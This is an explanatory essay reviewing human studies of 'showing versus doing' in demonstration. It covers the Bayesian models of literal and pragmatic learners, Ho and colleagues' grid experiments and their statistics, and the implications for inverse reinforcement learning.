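# Do people demonstrate differently when they teach? The evidence from human studies

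## Doing a task and showing it to someone

People learn many skills by watching someone else perform them. Tying a shoelace is one example, since words alone rarely teach it and a finished bow reveals almost nothing about how to make one. A parent tying her own shoes on the way out of the house does it quickly and without much thought, but she ties differently when she is showing a child how. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes how people who are teaching slow down, exaggerate their motions, pause at the important steps and repeat some of them.

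The parent ties the shoe either way, but for different purposes. Doing means performing a task for its own result, without regard to what an onlooker will learn. Showing means performing it at least partly so that a learner will draw the right conclusion from it, though a parent who shows the knot usually wants the shoe tied as well.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone cooking a chicken for dinner. Normally, she works as efficiently as she can while keeping the raw meat away from other food. If a complete novice is watching, she might also make a point of washing her hands thoroughly where the novice can see it. This shows the novice that raw chicken must not touch the other ingredients. The novice needs to learn what the cook wants and what she wants to avoid, more than her exact hand movements, in order to behave sensibly in another kitchen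 with other dishes. Researchers write such knowledge down as a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each state or outcome. For example, it might give 10 points for a cooked dinner and take away 50 for a salad with raw chicken juice in it.

An onlooker's presence does not by itself turn doing into showing. Adult chimpanzees crack palm nuts with stones in full view of the young, and rarely correct their technique or encourage them; adolescents can take up to four years to become proficient. Gärdenfors (2017), in *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching*, contrasts this with human demonstration, for which he gives four criteria:

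1. The demonstrator actually performs the actions that make up the task.
2. The demonstrator makes sure that the learner attends to them.
3. The demonstrator intends the learner to perceive the right actions in the correct sequence.
4. The demonstrator exaggerates some of the actions and slows them down, to help the learner perceive the important features.

In a demonstration, unlike a pantomime, the demonstrator actually performs the task. A tennis teacher who swings a racket without a ball is pantomiming a stroke. The criteria about attention and intention require more understanding of other minds, because the demonstrator must notice that the learner lacks some knowledge before she can try to supply it.

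Gärdenfors reached this list by conceptual analysis, not by experiment, and it fits some cases better than others. The order of the actions is most of what a learner needs to see when someone demonstrates tying a shoelace, but it matters much less in a lesson about raw meat. Demonstrators also don't always slow down. *Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning* (Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which parents moved more slowly when they showed an infant how to turn on a light switch, but faster when they showed how to make an object rattle. Presumably a sharp, quick shake demonstrates rattling better than a slow one.

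### The learner's side

Here, "demonstrator" means the person whose actions the learner watches, whether that person is just doing the task or showing it to someone. Learners can assume different things about the demonstrator, which affects what they conclude.

A literal learner assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task. When it sees the cook scrub her hands for half a minute, it concludes that clean hands must be worth that much time to her, or that she is dawdling. A pragmatic learner assumes the demonstrator chose her actions to inform it, so it concludes that the cook is washing so long and so visibly because she wants someone to notice, and that the washing must therefore be important.

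Ho, Cushman and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation. If a friend says he ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator, the listener expects to find some left. The statement would still be literally true if he had eaten all of it, but then a friend who wanted to be informative would have said "all". Pragmatic learners interpret actions the same way, assuming that the demonstrator is trying to be informative. Unlike literal learners, they therefore risk seeing a lesson where none was intended, such as when a cook scrubs absent-mindedly.

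Designers of machines that learn from people must also choose whether to assume that a person is doing a task or showing it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, has typically assumed that the expert is only doing the task. If people show the task when they know a machine is learning from them, the machine may miss information they deliberately put into their actions, or wrongly infer that they enjoy a detour they took to teach it.

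### Three claims, and a design that separates them

The idea that people teach by showing combines three claims:

- Demonstrators change what they do when they want someone to learn.
- Learners gain from the change.
- Learners gain further by knowing that someone is teaching them.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. A coach could change her tennis swing for her pupils without helping them, if she exaggerates it so heavily that they copy the exaggeration and play worse. A change could also help all observers equally. For example, a cook who washes her hands three times gives any observer more information, even one who has never considered that the washing might be for his benefit.

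Ho, Cushman and colleagues used a two-stage experiment that can test all three, with different people in each stage. In the first stage, participants steered a marker across a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. The experimenters told everyone the relevant facts, such as which colours were safe and which lost them points. One group only had to earn points. The other group was also told that a partner would see their moves, and that the partner's later success would count towards their own bonus. In the second stage, new participants watched the recorded moves and tried to work out the facts for themselves. Some of these learners were told that the demonstrator was trying to communicate with them, and others were not. The experiment therefore had four combinations of demonstrator and learner instructions.

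| | Learner hears nothing about the demonstrator's aim | Learner hears that the demonstrator is trying to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator does the task | Baseline | The learner looks for a lesson that the demonstrator did not intend |
| Demonstrator shows the task | A gain over the baseline comes from the demonstrator's changed actions | A further gain comes from the learner's knowledge |

Researchers can test the claim about demonstrators without any learners, by comparing the moves people make when doing a task with those they make when showing it. To test whether learners benefit from the difference, researchers can give all learners the same instructions and compare those who watched showing with those who watched doing. To test whether knowing that the demonstrator is teaching also helps, they can play the same recordings to two groups of learners and tell only one group that the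 demonstrator was teaching.

In the top right cell, the experimenters told learners that the demonstrator was teaching them, when the demonstrator was only doing the task. This cell helps separate two explanations. If learners do better whenever they are told they are being taught, even when they aren't, the instruction may simply make them pay closer attention. If being told this helps only when the demonstrator really was showing, a pattern statisticians call an interaction, then pragmatic interpretation is the better explanation.

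A small difference between informed and uninformed learners is hard to interpret, because learners who aren't told the demonstrator's aim may guess it. Someone who watches a marker move back and forth over every orange tile may well suspect that the demonstrator is trying to communicate something, and will then reason pragmatically without prompting. The experiment would then underestimate how much pragmatic interpretation contributes.

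### Behaviour that resembles showing

People also change their actions when someone is watching, even if they are not teaching. Hamilton and Lind (2016), in *Audience effects*, define an audience effect as a change in behaviour caused by being observed by another person, or by believing that one is. They distinguish it from social facilitation, a response to the mere presence of another member of the species, which occurs even in cockroaches. According to *Social signalling as a framework for second-person neuroscience* (2022), the feeling that someone is watching through a camera can be enough to cause an audience effect. An early meta-analysis by Bond and Titus, summarised in *Inhibiting responses under the watch of a recently synchronized peer increases self-monitoring*, found that observation improved performance on simple tasks and worsened it on complex ones.

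In the grid experiments, only the showing group knew that another person would see their moves, so the two groups differed in audience as well as in purpose. An audience effect could therefore explain some of the difference in their moves, but probably not all of it. Nervousness or extra care might make people slower, neater or more erratic, but neither would obviously lead them across several different safe colours on the way to the goal, as the showing group did to teach a learner which colours were safe. A third group that knew about an observer but had no reason to teach would have separated the two explanations more directly.

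Coordinating with a partner is more like showing. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, discuss joint tasks such as lifting a table, in which people can send signals through the movements the task requires. Someone carrying a heavy box with a friend might slow down more than necessary to signal that she is about to put it down. The friend needs to predict her next movement in time to respond, but he does not need to remember it later or use it elsewhere, as a learner would.

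The two purposes leave similar traces in movement. McEllin, Knoblich and Sebanz (2018), in *Distinct kinematic markers of demonstration and joint action coordination?*, had people play short melodies on a virtual xylophone, either alone, for a watching learner, or together with a partner. Players made larger movements for a learner and with a partner alike. With a partner they also adjusted their speed, in ways that depended on whether the partner knew the melody. The researchers found no movement cue that was unique to teaching. I would not lean too hard on that absence, one might say, given

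 the size of the experiment. McEllin, in *Investigating the Production and Perception of Movement Cues in Joint Action*, the doctoral thesis that contains the same work, reports 12 pairs in the teaching experiment, a number chosen to detect a large effect. A subtler marker of teaching could have escaped notice.

Sacheli and colleagues suggest looking at variation across repetitions instead. People who coordinate tend to vary their movements less so that their partner can predict them, whereas variation seems to help in teaching. The evidence on teaching is more limited and comes from two studies with infants. Only one of them, by Fukuyama and colleagues, observed caregivers, who varied their movements more when the infant showed no sign of learning and less once the infant succeeded.

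Showing off differs from showing in what the onlooker is meant to believe. Ho, Cushman and colleagues imagine a cyclist who lets go of the handlebars while a friend is watching. She wants the friend to learn that she can balance without her hands, and does not care whether the friend learns to do it. Driving a Maserati to convey one's income works the same way. These are costly signals, acts that inform others about a person partly because they are expensive or difficult.

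A single movement can serve several of these purposes. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* (Vesper and Sevdalis, 2020) describes an ensemble musician who sways her upper body to tell a colleague that she is about to start playing. This helps the two stay together and may also move the audience. Gärdenfors mentions an apprentice who shows her teacher that she has mastered a task. She performs the right actions in the right order while the teacher watches closely, but the teacher already knows the task and learns only that she can do it.

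### Two measures of size

Studies in this field measure different things, from looking time in seconds to the number of correct answers. Two statistics make their results easier to compare.

The standardised difference between means is used for quantities such as time or distance. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. If people take 10 seconds on average to do a task and 12 seconds to show it, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds in each group, the standardised difference is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. If the times also follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of the people who show the task are slower than the average person who does it, compared with 50 per cent at a standardised difference of zero.

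Readers often have to calculate the standardised difference themselves. In the first experiment of Ho, Littman and colleagues, participants who were showing the task took a path that gave away their goal on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for participants who were doing it. The reported standard errors imply a standardised difference of about 0.8, while the reported significance test implies about 1.05. Both values are large by the usual conventions in psychology, but the second decimal place means little.

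The odds ratio applies to answers that are either right or wrong. Odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. If 60 of 100 learners answer correctly after watching someone do a task, their odds are 1.5. If 75 of 100 answer correctly after watching someone show it, their odds are 3. The odds ratio is 3 divided by 1.5, or 2, although accuracy has risen only from 60 to 75 per cent.

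Mistaking an odds ratio for a ratio of accuracies makes effects look much bigger than they are, and the wording in the literature makes this mistake easy. Ho, Cushman and colleagues write that showing increased learners' accuracy "by 1.5 times" in their first experiment. That figure is an odds ratio, because it comes from a logistic regression, which works in odds. For a learner with a 70 per cent chance of a correct answer, an odds ratio of 1.5 means a rise to about 78 per cent. Multiplying the accuracy itself by 1.5 would give 105 per cent.

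## A model of demonstrators who choose actions for what they reveal

A cook who washes her hands so that a novice will notice has to guess what he will conclude from watching her. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues model this guess mathematically to predict how people will act differently when they want to teach.

The model grew out of earlier work on teaching by example. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) describe a teacher who must choose the examples that will help the learner most, and a learner who must work out the concept, knowing that the teacher chose them to help. Someone teaching "even numbers", for instance, does better with 2, 18 and 202 than with 2, 2 and 2. Ho and colleagues replaced the examples with trajectories, sequences of situations and actions such as a route across a grid.

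### From doing to showing

The model starts with a doer, a demonstrator who only wants to get the task done. Every action open to her has a value: the total reward she can expect if she takes it now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. She picks each action in proportion to the exponential of its value:

$$P_{\text{do}}(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\left(Q_R(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q_R(s,a')/\lambda\right)}$$

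Here *a* is the action, *s* the situation, *R* the reward function and *Q* the value, and λ sets how erratic the demonstrator is. If one action is worth a point more than another, she picks it about 2.7 times as often when λ is 1, and about 7.4 times as often when λ is 0.5. As λ approaches zero, her chance of taking the best action approaches 1. When each action's outcome is certain, the probability of a trajectory *j* is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

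A literal learner watches the trajectory and assumes that a doer produced it. For each possible reward function, it asks how likely a doer would have been to act this way, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{literal}}(R \mid j) = \frac{P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

*P(R)* is what the learner believed beforehand. This step gives actions their ordinary meaning. Actions have no dictionary meaning to build on, as words do. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues propose that people instead build on what an action would reveal if the person acting were only doing the task.

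A demonstrator who is showing knows the true reward function and wants the learner to find it. She considers how strongly a literal learner would believe in it after each trajectory, and picks a trajectory in proportion to that belief, raised to a power α:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{literal}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{literal}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent α measures how hard she tries to be informative. When α is near 0, she picks at random among the trajectories that do not rule out the truth. When α is 1, she is twice as likely to pick a trajectory that would leave the learner twice as confident in the truth. When α is very large, she always picks the most informative trajectory.

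Finally, a pragmatic learner applies Bayes' rule again, this time assuming that the demonstrator is showing:

$$P_{\text{pragmatic}}(R \mid j) = \frac{P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

### Grass and pavement

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the model with a person who shows a robot whether it may walk on the grass. The robot already knows that pavement is always allowed. Suppose the grass and pavement routes are equally good for the person if grass is allowed, and the robot initially thinks grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden.

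A doer takes the pavement half the time if grass is allowed, and always if it is forbidden. A literal learner who sees her on the pavement therefore believes that grass is forbidden with probability

$$\frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac23$$

If it sees her on the grass, it is certain that grass is allowed.

Now suppose she is showing, with α equal to 1, and grass is allowed. The learner would assign the truth a probability of 1 if she walked on the grass and 1/3 if she took the pavement. She chooses between the two in proportion to these probabilities, so she walks on the grass with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 3/4. If grass is forbidden, she takes the pavement every time.

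A pragmatic learner knows this, so it reasons that she would have taken the pavement only a quarter of the time if grass were allowed. When it sees her on the pavement, it believes that grass is forbidden with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4), or 4/5. Her choice of the pavement is stronger evidence because she passed up a good opportunity to walk on the grass.

Larger values of α push both numbers up:

| α | Chance that she walks on the grass when it is allowed | Pragmatic learner's belief that grass is forbidden, after seeing her on the pavement |
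|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 9/10 | 10/11 |
| Very large | Always | Certain |

In their own illustration, Milli and Dragan use the bottom row, where the person always walks on the grass if it is allowed. They also point out that it is unrealistic to expect people to find the most informative action every time.

The example also shows how much the three claims can differ. A learner that must answer yes or no is right 3/4 of the time after watching a doer and 7/8 of the time after watching someone who shows with α equal to 1. That gain comes entirely from the demonstrator, because the pragmatic learner gives the same answers as the literal learner. Both guess "forbidden" when they see her on the pavement, and the pragmatic learner is just more confident. So even if people reason as the model describes, knowing that someone is teaching may not make learners more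 accurate. This knowledge should matter more when there are many possible answers, or when a learner has to decide how much to risk on one.

A learner may not know whether a demonstrator is doing or showing. If it considers the two equally likely, its belief after seeing her on the pavement is 8/11, which is between the literal and the pragmatic answers. If it sees her on the grass, it learns about her purpose as well as about the grass, and the probability it gives to showing rises from 1/2 to 3/5.

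The reasoning can continue past the pragmatic learner. A demonstrator could anticipate this learner and walk on the grass 5/6 of the time when it is allowed. A learner who anticipated that would, after seeing her on the pavement, believe with probability 6/7 that the grass is forbidden. The next round gives 7/8 and 8/9, and the values keep approaching 1, at which point walking on the pavement would always mean that the grass is forbidden. Ho and colleagues stop much earlier, because models of this kind tend to predict people's behaviour best with only a few layers of reasoning.

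### Planning over the learner's beliefs

The formula for showing has no term for what the demonstrator wants from the task. How unpleasant an action is matters only indirectly, through what the learner expects of someone just doing the task, so she would walk through wet grass to teach the learner something however much she disliked it. The method also requires a list of complete trajectories up to some maximum length, from which she picks one at the start.

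Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced this with a planner that keeps track of two things at once: where the demonstrator is, and what a literal learner believes so far. At each step she collects the ordinary task reward plus a bonus for any rise in the learner's belief in the truth:

$$\text{reward for showing} = \text{task reward} + \beta \times \left(b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}}\right)$$

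Here *b* is the probability that the learner assigns to the true reward function. The weight β (written κ in the 2018 paper) sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. When β is 0, she plans her actions without considering the learner. *Communication in Action* uses the same scheme. Ho and colleagues note that the scheme could also describe someone who wants to hide her intentions, if she were rewarded for misleading the learner.

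In the grass example, suppose wet shoes would lose her 1 point, and the learner doesn't know she minds. Walking on the grass raises its belief that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1. Taking the pavement lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3. The grass is therefore better for teaching by 2/3, and she should walk on it once β is greater than 1.5.

Planning step by step also lets her respond to chance. If an action can fail, she cannot choose a complete trajectory in advance, but she can decide what to do after each outcome. However, the model assumes that she knows exactly what the learner believes at every moment. Ho and colleagues concede in their 2018 paper that this is rarely true.

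### What showing should look like

The model's predictions differ from those of plain planning in several ways, the simplest of which concerns the choice between two equally good routes. In a grid three tiles wide and two tiles high, a demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row, and each top corner is a possible goal. She can reach the left corner by going left and then up, or up and then left. A plain planner has no reason to prefer either route. But going up first is also a sensible way to start toward the right corner, so a doer who wanted the right corner and reached the left one by mistake would more likely have gone up first. Going left first therefore leaves less doubt about her goal. Ho and colleagues prove that in a case like this, a demonstrator who is showing must prefer the less ambiguous route.

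The proof does not guarantee a strong preference. Suppose a doer heading for the left corner takes each route 47 per cent of the time, while a doer heading for the right corner ends up in the left one 5 per cent of the time by going up first and 1 per cent by going left first. A literal learner would be about 98 per cent sure of the goal after the left-first route and 90 per cent sure after the up-first route. With α at 1, the demonstrator would go left first only 49 per cent of the time and up first 45 per cent. With α at 10, she would go left first 69 per cent of the time. An experiment might therefore find no difference only because people don't try very hard when the goal is already obvious.

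The model also predicts more varied routes. On the grid of coloured tiles, suppose everyone knows that white is safe, but each of three other colours may be safe or dangerous. A plain planner takes the shortest safe path, whatever the colours of its tiles. A demonstrator who is teaching should prefer safe coloured tiles to white ones, because the learner already knows that white is safe, and should visit several colours. There are eight possible combinations, so the learner starts by giving the true one a probability of 1/8. If each visit settled the question for one colour, that probability would rise to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. The last colour would add four times as much as the first, so a demonstrator who has begun to teach has good reason to finish. Ho and colleagues call this variation across safe colours targeted variability. A careless person's route would also vary, but it would cross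 dangerous tiles too.

A stranger prediction is that a demonstrator may loop, stepping back and forth over the same safe tiles without getting closer to the goal. This makes sense if each crossing adds evidence and the way back doesn't suggest anything false. Suppose a doer is twice as likely to step onto orange when it is safe as when it isn't. Starting from even odds, the learner's belief that orange is safe rises to 2/3 after one crossing, 4/5 after two and 8/9 after three. With β at 10, these rises are worth about 1.7, 1.3 and 0.9 points. If the time each crossing takes loses her 1 point, she should cross twice and then move on.

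A planner who tracked only her position could not loop deliberately, because she would face the same choice each time she returned to a tile. If she tracked the learner's belief too, the second visit would differ from the first. The 2016 model could also produce loops, but only within its maximum trajectory length.

Loops also depend on a learner who expects people to be erratic, because a perfect doer would never loop and a learner who expected perfection couldn't make sense of one. In their simulations, Ho and colleagues set the equivalent of λ to 0.08 for the actual doer but to 3.0 for the doer the learner imagines. Someone choosing between two actions practically never takes one that is 2 points worse at 0.08, but does so about a third of the time at 3.0. They chose these values to make the simulated routes resemble people's. This is reasonable for a simulation, but it means the model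 doesn't predict from first principles how much people will repeat themselves.

The model's most distinctive prediction is that demonstrators may take risks to show what they expect to happen. In another version of the grid, green "jumper" tiles can carry the demonstrator over the next tile. Strong jumpers work 3/4 of the time and weak ones 1/4. A learner could find out which kind they are by counting successful jumps over safe tiles. But if the demonstrator tries to jump over a red tile, where she would lose 10 points by landing, she also shows that she expects the jump to work, since she would be unlikely to risk it with a weak jumper.

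An observer can learn the right lesson from such an attempt even when it fails. A failed jump over harmless ground shifts even odds to 3 to 1 in favour of weak jumpers. Suppose a doer would be six times as likely to attempt the jump over red if the jumpers were strong. The attempt then multiplies the odds that the jumpers are strong by 6, and the failure divides them by 3, leaving odds of 2 to 1 in favour of strong jumpers.

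This prediction can separate two kinds of teaching. Ho and colleagues simulated one demonstrator who assumes that the learner infers her intentions, and another who assumes that the learner only tallies causes and effects. Both jumped more often than a plain planner. Only the first took more risky jumps, because a learner who only tallies outcomes learns no more from a jump over red than from a safe one.

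### Could people really compute this?

One objection to this model is that nobody could do all these calculations while walking across a grid. To evaluate a single step, the demonstrator must work out how it would change the learner's belief, which requires knowing what a doer would have done under every possible reward function. She must then repeat this for all the steps that might follow. With eight reward functions, the learner's belief is a set of eight probabilities, which can take infinitely many values. Even the researchers had to approximate. They kept a finite set of beliefs likely to come up, rounded every new belief to the nearest one in the set, and solved that smaller problem by computer.

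Ho and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves and reply that their model describes the problem people are solving and what a good solution looks like, but does not specify the mental process people use to reach it. Psychologists call this a computational-level account. Shafto and colleagues defend their model of teaching by example in the same way. They argue that it can help explain why people act as they do even if people only approximate the best solution, and that researchers can then study where limits such as imperfect memory cause people to depart from that solution.

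I find the reply sound, a sceptic might answer, but it gives something up.

If the model doesn't describe how people choose their actions, a good fit between its predictions and people's routes cannot show that people reason about a learner's beliefs. Simple habits might produce much the same behaviour. Someone who follows the rule "touch every safe colour" will take varied routes without considering what anyone thinks. Risky jumps are harder to explain this way, though a rule such as "do what would be foolish if the jumpers were weak" might still produce them.

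Changing what the learner already knows would separate the two better. If the learner already knows that orange is safe, a demonstrator who plans over the learner's beliefs should stop making detours across orange, while one who follows the rule will keep making them.

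## Adults asked to show a task on a grid

In 2016, Ho and colleagues tested the model's predictions on adults in two experiments, and they added a third in *Communication in Action*. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In each experiment, one group steered a marker across a small grid for a bonus, and another group also had to show a partner something about the task. Both groups knew the same facts, so differences in knowledge could not explain differences in their routes.

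### Three possible goals

In the first experiment, the grid had three possible goals, marked %, # and &. Sixty people took part, and the researchers left out one whose data were incomplete. Everyone began with practice rounds in which they had to find the reward for themselves. People in the doing group then read where the reward was and earned a bonus based on how many correct goals they reached. People in the showing group read instructions such as "Show your partner that the reward is at location &", and their bonus depended on how well a randomly matched partner did after seeing their moves. Everyone played the same nine rounds, three for each goal.

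The & goal was above and to the right of the start, so a demonstrator could go up and then right, or right and then up. Someone heading for # might also start by moving right, so the model favours going up first, which means entering & from the left. For the % goal, the less ambiguous routes entered from above. Each person did three rounds per goal, and the researchers counted how many times they entered from the less ambiguous side.

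People who were showing entered the goal the less ambiguous way in 61 per cent of rounds, compared with 35 per cent for people who were doing (F(1,57) = 16.17, p < .001). Both groups did this more often when the goal was % than when it was &, but the researchers found no sign that the gap between the groups depended on the goal.

The showing group still took a more ambiguous route in about two rounds out of five. This isn't surprising, because a marker that stops on & already shows the goal. A reviewer of an earlier draft by Ho and colleagues asked what use the clearer route was to a learner who could see where the marker ended up. The experiment measured only the demonstrators, so it can't show whether the clearer route helped learners. It does suggest that people choose clearer routes even when they gain little by it, at least when the clearer route isn't longer.

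On the way to the third goal, #, people who were showing changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 of 3 rounds, compared with 0.26 for people who were doing (t(44.2) = 2.18, p = .03). The model had predicted no difference between the two groups. Ho and colleagues suggest that the people who were showing wanted to signal that they were heading directly for the goal. The marker could not move diagonally, so a zigzag was the closest they could get to a straight line.

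This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers noticed the swerving in plots of the routes and then tested it on the same data, so it is more likely to be a fluke than the p-value suggests. The comparison to a plain planner is also a problem. For a goal two tiles up and two tiles across, four of the six shortest routes zigzag, so a planner with no preference among them would zigzag most of the time. People in both groups usually turned at most once on the way to #. They seem to prefer routes with few turns, a preference that neither model includes, and the showing group may have set it aside for reasons other than teaching.

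In the same set of reviews, one reviewer doubted that the difference between the groups would still appear in a single statistical analysis covering both the instructions and the goals. The published version includes such an analysis for % and &, and the difference is clear. That analysis leaves out #, for which the researchers ran the separate test.

### Coloured tiles

The second experiment used the grid of coloured tiles, where a learner knows only that white is safe. Reaching the yellow goal was worth 10 points in total, and stepping on a dangerous tile lost 2 points. Each point was worth 2 cents, on top of a base payment of $1. Sixty people took part, and the researchers analysed data from 58 of them, 29 in each group.

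Participants first played eight pairs of practice rounds, so every demonstrator had already been in the learner's position. In the first round of each pair, they learned which colours were dangerous by stepping on them and losing points. In the second, they applied this knowledge to a new grid without feedback.

In the eight rounds that followed, one for each combination of safe and dangerous colours, both groups knew which colours were safe. People in the showing group also knew that their partner would not see their points and would have to use what they learned on a different grid. The researchers promised to add the partner's points to the demonstrator's bonus, but paid each demonstrator as if the partner had done as well as possible.

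Ho and colleagues compared the routes in three ways:

- **Variety of colours.** They calculated the entropy of each person's visits to coloured tiles. Entropy is zero if all the visits are to one colour, and rises as a person spreads them more evenly over several.
- **Staying on colour.** They took the share of a person's steps that were on coloured tiles, counting from the first coloured tile she reached.
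- **Revisiting.** They counted how often people returned to a tile they had already been on, as a sign of looping.

All three measures were higher in the showing group. The table below also includes results for the three-goal grid. The last two columns are calculated from the published statistics, assuming equal group sizes.

| Measure | Showing | Doing | Standardised difference implied by the significance test | Standardised difference implied by the means and standard errors |
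|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ambiguous entries to % and &, out of 3 | 1.82 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| Swerving routes to #, out of 3 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.57 | Not available |
| Entropy of colours visited | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Share of steps on coloured tiles | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Tiles revisited | 1.38 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.51 |

Most of these differences are large by the usual conventions in psychology, but they don't always look large in the raw numbers. The share of steps on coloured tiles rose by only five percentage points, but the standardised difference is large because people within each group varied little on this measure.

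Rounding can explain most of the disagreement between the last two columns, but not for revisited tiles. The published t value there is 2.82, while the means and standard errors imply about 5.8, so at least one of the printed numbers must be wrong. The showing group revisited more tiles under either value, but it is unclear whether the effect is fairly large or very large. People in that group also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 around their average of 1.38. A few demonstrators in the experiment took routes of more than 25 steps.

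In the draft that the reviewers saw, Ho and colleagues gave the share of steps on coloured tiles as 0.82 for showing and 0.87 for doing, the reverse of the published figures. Two reviewers pointed out that these numbers contradicted the text. The published order is probably right. Ho and colleagues later analysed the data with a slightly different measure, which counted coloured tiles over the whole route, and it was also higher in the showing group (z = 5.46).

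The average for entropy may understate how much people varied their routes when they could, because in four of the eight combinations at most one colour was safe, so demonstrators could not show a variety of safe colours. In simulations, too, the size of the difference between showing and doing depended on which colours were safe.

### More informative, or just more random?

A reviewer of the draft by Ho and colleagues objected that more varied routes might simply be sloppier, and suggested comparing the showing model with an ordinary planner that acts more erratically.

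People's scores are the simplest evidence against sloppiness. Someone who wandered at random would step on dangerous tiles and lose points, but Ho and colleagues found no difference between the groups in total points (p = .80). The printed t value, .026, does not match that p-value and is probably a misprint for .26, but neither value would indicate a detectable difference.

The published version also includes the comparison that the reviewer asked for. For each group and colour combination, the researchers adjusted the plain planner's λ, which sets how erratic it is, to best fit people's moves. For the doing group, the best value was 0.02 in seven of the eight combinations and 0.04 in the other. For the showing group, it was higher in four combinations and reached 0.30 in one of them. So the plain planner sometimes needed to be more erratic to fit the moves of people who were showing. Even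 with λ adjusted, the showing model fitted their moves better.

The showing model had four adjustable parameters and the plain planner had only one, which weakens this comparison because a more flexible model can fit almost any data better. However, the plain planner still fit the doing group's data better, which would be hard to explain if flexibility were all that mattered.

Later analyses dealt with flexibility more formally, using a likelihood-ratio test. This test measures how much more probable people's actual moves are under a larger model than under a smaller one contained within it, and whether the improvement is more than the extra adjustable parameters would produce by chance. Ho and colleagues' 2018 analysis used the newer model, in which the demonstrator takes the learner's beliefs into account when planning. In the smaller model, she assumes the learner expects people to move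 at random. Such a learner couldn't learn anything from her moves, so she would have no reason to do more than the task itself. The test rejected the smaller model for seven of the eight combinations in the showing group and for one of eight in the doing group. Even with no real effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one rejection about a third of the time, so the single rejection in the doing group is weak evidence.

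In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues fitted the models to each person separately. The larger model, which adds planning over beliefs, had three extra parameters, so the test statistic should average about 3 per person if that planning did not improve the fit. It averaged 3.47 for people doing the task and 13.50 for people showing it. The researchers then shuffled people between the two groups 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one.

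A simulated learner also used the routes to estimate the probability that the demonstrator was teaching. This probability was higher for people who were showing the task, but only by about 9 percentage points. The routes therefore gave some evidence of the demonstrator's purpose, though it was often weak.

Together, these results make randomness an unlikely explanation. They don't rule out simple habits such as touching every safe colour, because the tests only compared planning that accounts for a learner's beliefs with planning for the task alone. All three analyses used the same 58 people, so they count as one experiment.

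### Jumping over red tiles

The third experiment used the jumper tiles, which can carry the marker over the next tile. Eighty people took part, 41 in the showing group and 39 in the doing group. They started at the bottom of the grid and earned 50 points for reaching the goal. They lost 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile.

Participants first practised on 16 grids where they worked out whether the jumpers were strong or weak, winning 50 points if they were right and losing 50 if they were wrong. In the main part, both groups knew the answer from the start. They played eight grids twice, once with strong jumpers and once with weak ones. The showing group also knew that a partner would watch their moves and then say which kind the jumpers were. The demonstrator would win 50 points if the partner answered correctly and lose 50 otherwise.

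Ho and colleagues counted an action as a jump if it had any chance of moving the marker two tiles, whether or not it did. People who were showing the task made 0.71 more jumps per round than people who were doing it (t(79.71) = 5.22), or about 11 more over the 16 rounds. The standardised difference is about 1.2, calculated from the t value as if this were a simple comparison of two groups.

Their jumps were also more likely to be risky, meaning they had some chance of ending on a red tile. The logistic regression coefficient was 0.98, an odds ratio of about 2.7. For example, if a fifth of jumps were risky when people were doing the task, about two-fifths would be risky when they were showing it.

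The extra jumps would help even a learner who only counts successes and failures. The model predicts the extra risk for a demonstrator who relies on the learner to think, "She wouldn't have tried that unless she expected it to work."

The same reasoning can work for weak jumpers. A demonstrator could step off a green tile where the next tile is harmless but the one after it is red. She would land on red only if the jumper carried her two tiles, so her willingness to try suggests she expects that it won't. The researchers' definition of a risky jump includes this case.

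These risks were worth taking. With strong jumpers, a jump over a red tile failed a quarter of the time, so it lost 2.5 points on average. The demonstrator gained 50 points if the partner answered correctly and lost 50 if not, so each percentage point added to the partner's chance of being right was worth 1 point on average. A jump over red would therefore make up for its average loss if it made the partner 2.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly, even before counting any steps it saved.

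Ho and colleagues see the risky jumps as strong evidence that people plan with a learner's understanding of intentions in mind. The result fits this explanation well, but there are others. None of the practice grids had a safe way to try out a jumper, so people in the showing group may have repeated for their partner the kind of jump that had taught them the answer, without thinking about what it would reveal about their expectations. They may also have worried less about losing 10 points when 50 depended on the partner, and so used the closest jumper.

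An experiment could separate these explanations by telling demonstrators that their partner thinks the marker moves by itself. The outcomes of the jumps would be just as informative, but the partner would not see intentions behind them. If people take risks to reveal what they expect, most of the extra risky jumps should disappear.

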